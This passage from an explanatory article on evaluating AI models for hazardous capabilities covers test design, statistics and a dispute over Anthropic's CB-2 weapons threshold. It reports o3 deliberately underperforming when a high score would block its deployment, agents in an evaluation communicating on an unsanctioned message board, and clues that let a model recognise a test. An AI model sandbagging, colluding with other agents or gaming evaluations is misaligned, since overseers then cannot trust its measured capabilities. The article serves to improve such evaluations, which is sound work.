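OpenAI measured deliberate underperformance with a question-and-answer test in which o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. The model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in capability training, and in 10.8% by the time of its release. If a model deliberately failed 10.8% of its attempts at random, a true success rate of 30% would be measured as about 27%. The error would be much larger if the model underperformed mainly on the most hazardous tasks.

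OpenAI also ran a version in which a low score would block deployment. Awareness rose during training in the first version but not in this one, so the stated consequences of the score affected the model's reasoning. An evaluator can likewise keep the questions fixed and reverse the stated consequences. A difference in scores would be direct evidence that the model deliberately underperformed.

Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no underperformance of this kind. However, Anthropic reports that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

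### Are hazard-heavy tests easier to recognise?

A model's awareness of being tested depends on the kind of test. As o3 began to mention alignment tests more often, its awareness of being in an alignment test stayed at zero on capability tests. Those capability tests were difficult engineering problems, so the result doesn't show how a model would react to a series of questions about pathogens.

Enriched subsets are likely to be conspicuous as tests because hazard-prone tasks are much more common in them than in ordinary use. In the running example, these tasks make up 2% of the population but all of a perfectly enriched subset, so they are 50 times as common there. Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a request comes from a test. Seeing that the request is hazard-prone raises that chance to about 34% if the test is a perfectly enriched subset, and to about 20% if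 it is a stratified set with equal numbers of hazard-prone and other tasks. If the test is a broad sample, the chance stays at 1%.

This calculation uses only the subject of the request. Unnaturally neat instructions and invented company names are further clues that the request is a test. Several hazardous tasks in the same conversation are another clue, so the evaluator should run each task in a separate conversation.

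### The same tasks in two settings

The most useful check is to give the model the same tasks in two settings, one more test-like than the other. In a hacking test, for example, one version might tell the model to find hidden text on a vulnerable server called "target". The other would put the same vulnerability in a realistic code repository, with ordinary file names and a request that resembles an employee's message. Both versions should use the same tools, time limit and grading.

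If the model hid half its ability in the test-like version, its success rate might be 15% there and 30% in the realistic version. The two models in the running example differ by the same amount, so 61 to 118 tasks would give 80% power, depending on how closely results in the two versions agree. Detecting a smaller gap, between 20% and 30%, would take about 150 to 290 tasks.

A realistic version may simply be easier. To check, the evaluator can run both versions on an older model that rarely shows awareness. If the older model also does better on the realistic version, its gain is an estimate of the difference in difficulty.

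Equal scores don't prove that awareness had no effect, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. The evaluator should therefore measure awareness in each version. Suppose the model shows awareness in 60% of the test-like tasks and succeeds on 24%, and shows awareness in 20% of the realistic tasks and succeeds on 28%. Success is 4 points higher where awareness is 40 points lower, so removing the remaining 20 points of awareness might raise the success rate to 30%. This extrapolation assumes that the change of setting affects success only through awareness, and that the evaluator detects awareness equally well in both versions.

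Evaluators can also compare a test result with rates in real use. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of conversations with its coding tool Codex. If such reasoning appears in a fifth of a test's transcripts, the model is probably responding to something in the test that is rare in real use.

### Was the elicitation strong enough?

A low score is evidence of low ability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed. The evaluator can check this by reading the failed attempts and sorting them by cause. A failed attempt is poor evidence about ability if the model refused, formatted its answer badly or stopped with most of its budget left, or if the software crashed. The evaluator can usually fix these problems and rerun the tasks.

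Suppose a model succeeds on 20 of 118 hazard-prone tasks, or 17%, below a threshold of 20%. The transcripts show that it refused 30 tasks and that crashes ended another 12 attempts. It succeeded on 26% of the 76 tasks it properly attempted. If it did equally well on the other 42, its overall score would exceed the threshold, and if it solved all 42, its score would be 53%. The evaluator should decide before the test which failures justify a rerun, because choosing them afterwards can bias the score in either direction.

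Testing a version of the model without refusal training removes most refusals, but that version may come from a different point in training and be weaker than the released model. The evaluator can check this by giving both versions harmless tasks that need the same skills. If the version without refusal training does worse, its results on the hazardous tasks probably understate the released model's hazardous capability.

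Broken or impossible tasks also lower a score. Claude Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of the 869 tasks (39%) in ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that not all of the tasks have a solution. If a fifth of them were impossible, the model would have solved 49% of the rest. A human expert can show that a sample of tasks is possible by completing them with the model's tools.

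To check whether the model had enough attempts, the evaluator can plot the score against the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with one attempt, 31% with four and 44% with 16. The score is still rising, so 44% is not the model's maximum. The evaluator can add attempts until the curve flattens, or report the score with the number of attempts allowed.

The strongest form of elicitation is usually to train the model on similar tasks. If a few dozen examples raise its score sharply, it probably had most of the ability already, because so few examples can't teach it much. Such training can also reveal deliberate underperformance. The evaluator should divide the training tasks from the scored ones by underlying flaw or method, so that none appears in both groups. If the model does much better on the training tasks than on the scored ones, it has learned those particular tasks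 instead of a general skill.

Attackers may later find better prompts and tools than the evaluator did. The evaluator can estimate how much they could gain by retesting an older model with current methods. If its score rises from 20% to 30%, the first evaluation missed a third of what the model could do. The same proportional gain would raise a new model's score from 17% to about 26%, so the evaluator shouldn't clear that model if the threshold is 20%.

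### How many independent trials were there?

The earlier correction for prompts from the same template works for any cluster of related tasks. For n tasks in clusters of size b, with a correlation of c between results in the same cluster, the effective sample size is

n/(1 + (b − 1)c).

Suppose a test set has 300 tasks based on 20 software flaws, with 15 tasks for each flaw. If the correlation c between results on tasks that share a flaw is 0.3, the effective sample size is 300/(1 + 14 × 0.3), or about 58. If a model fails all 300 tasks, the upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate is therefore about 5%, rather than the 1% that the rule of three gives for 300 independent tasks.

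Writing more tasks about the same flaws soon adds little to the effective sample. With 20 flaws and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks about the same flaw, the effective sample cannot exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many tasks the evaluator writes. With 40 flaws and 15 tasks each, it would be about 115.

Clustering can also make a comparison of two models much less likely to detect a real difference. If the 118 tasks per model in the running example came from only 20 flaws, again with a correlation of 0.3, the power would be about 43% instead of 80%.

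The evaluator can estimate c by dividing the variance between clusters by the total variance, p(1 − p). Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster. For the older model that had a 55% chance of success on some hazard-prone tasks and 5% on the rest, c is 0.04/0.1275, or about 0.31. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks then provide as much information about the average success rate as 262 independent tasks. When both models attempt the same tasks, c is the correlation between the differences in their scores. An estimate of c from a few clusters is rough, so a cautious evaluator should also calculate the result with a higher value of c.

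Separate attempts can also influence one another. METR found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. If one agent passes a solution to the others, c approaches 1 and the group counts as roughly one trial. The evaluator should start each attempt in a fresh environment, record its network traffic, and check whether successful transcripts share unusual code or text.

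### What to report

Reports of clinical trials usually show how many people the researchers screened, enrolled and analysed, and how many dropped out at each stage. A report on an enriched evaluation should give the same counts for tasks. The table does this for the newer model and the imperfect marker in the running example. The task population is a month of requests to a coding assistant.

| What to report | Example |
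|---|---|
| Question | Does the model succeed on more than 20% of hazard-prone requests? |
| Task population | All requests to the assistant in March |
| Marker | A classifier, with the version, instructions and cut-off that the evaluator fixed before testing |
| Share of candidates selected | The classifier flagged 310 of 8,700 random requests (3.6%) |
| Sampling rates | All 310 flagged requests, and 500 of the other 8,390 (6%) |
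| Marker-negative results | No successes in 500 |
| Results with 95% intervals | 42 successes on 310 flagged requests (13.5%, interval 10% to 18%), all on the 140 that experts had judged hazard-prone (30%, interval 23% to 38%) |
| Population that each number describes | 13.5% applies to flagged requests, and 30% to hazard-prone requests that the classifier finds |

The report should also give the results of the other checks, including the model's version, tools and number of attempts, the number of separate clusters, and the scores in the two settings. The intervals in the table assume that the requests are independent.

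A bad summary of this evaluation would be:

> The model succeeds on 13.5% of hazardous requests. This is below the 20% threshold, so it does not have the capability.

The 13.5% includes 170 flagged requests that the experts considered harmless, so it is not the success rate on hazardous ones. The conclusion would be wrong even without that mistake, because 42 successes prove that the model has the capability to some degree. A better summary would be:

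> The model succeeded on 42 of 140 flagged requests that experts had judged hazard-prone (30%, 95% interval 23% to 38%), which is above the 20% threshold. It had one attempt at each request and no refusal training. It succeeded on none of 500 random unflagged requests, so its success rate on those is probably below 0.6%. Its estimated success rate across all March requests is between about 0.4% and 1.2%. The test does not measure success on hazard-prone requests that the classifier missed.

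The second version gives the evidence for the threshold decision, and a reader can't easily mistake the 30% for a rate in ordinary use. The overall rate weights the flagged and unflagged results by their shares of the requests. It is uncertain mainly because the evaluator tested only 500 of the unflagged requests, and a larger audit would reduce that uncertainty.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2

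People can agree on an evaluation's results and still disagree about what those results justify. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both models, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic explained the thresholds in its report on Mythos 5.1. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace rare expert talent, and Anthropic considers the lack of such talent the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

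Anthropic's earlier judgements show how close it thought its models were to the CB-2 threshold. In June 2026, it placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. In September, it placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty". Later that month, it reached the same conclusion about Opus 5.5, partly because the model hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The argument therefore depends on test scores and on whether particular weaknesses persist. The August risk report lists a revision to the threshold, so these judgements may not all refer to the same standard.

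The main evidence Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 is an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. No team's report in this or any earlier exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

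Other results from the exercise were more worrying. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are opinions that were not tested against a control group, and teammates' opinions are unlikely to be independent. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for 13 out of 16 would be about 54% to 96%.

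The feasibility scores may also understate what the model makes possible. The teams reported significant problems with the software and tools, which Anthropic says were not necessarily due to the model's capability. A real weapons programme could fix such problems and spend months on the work. The low scores are therefore good evidence about a short project with those tools, but weaker evidence about a long project that could improve them.

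Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2 and thinks a modest improvement was unlikely to be enough. But Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that its method will catch a sudden jump in ability before it happens. Such a jump could come if someone finds a way around the weaknesses that currently hold the models back.

A model's chance of completing a weapons project could jump after a series of modest improvements. Suppose that a project needs five skills, and that a model has a 95% chance of performing well enough in each of four but only a 5% chance in the fifth, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Its chance of completing the project is about 4%. Improving the four stronger skills to 99% would raise this only to about 5%, but improving the fifth to 90% instead would raise it to about 73%. An evaluator who scored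 only complete projects would see little change until the fifth skill improved. Scoring that skill separately, with an alert threshold fixed in advance, could give earlier warning if it improved gradually over several models. It would give no warning if users supplied the missing judgement after the model's release, unless the evaluator had already tested the model with people who could do so.
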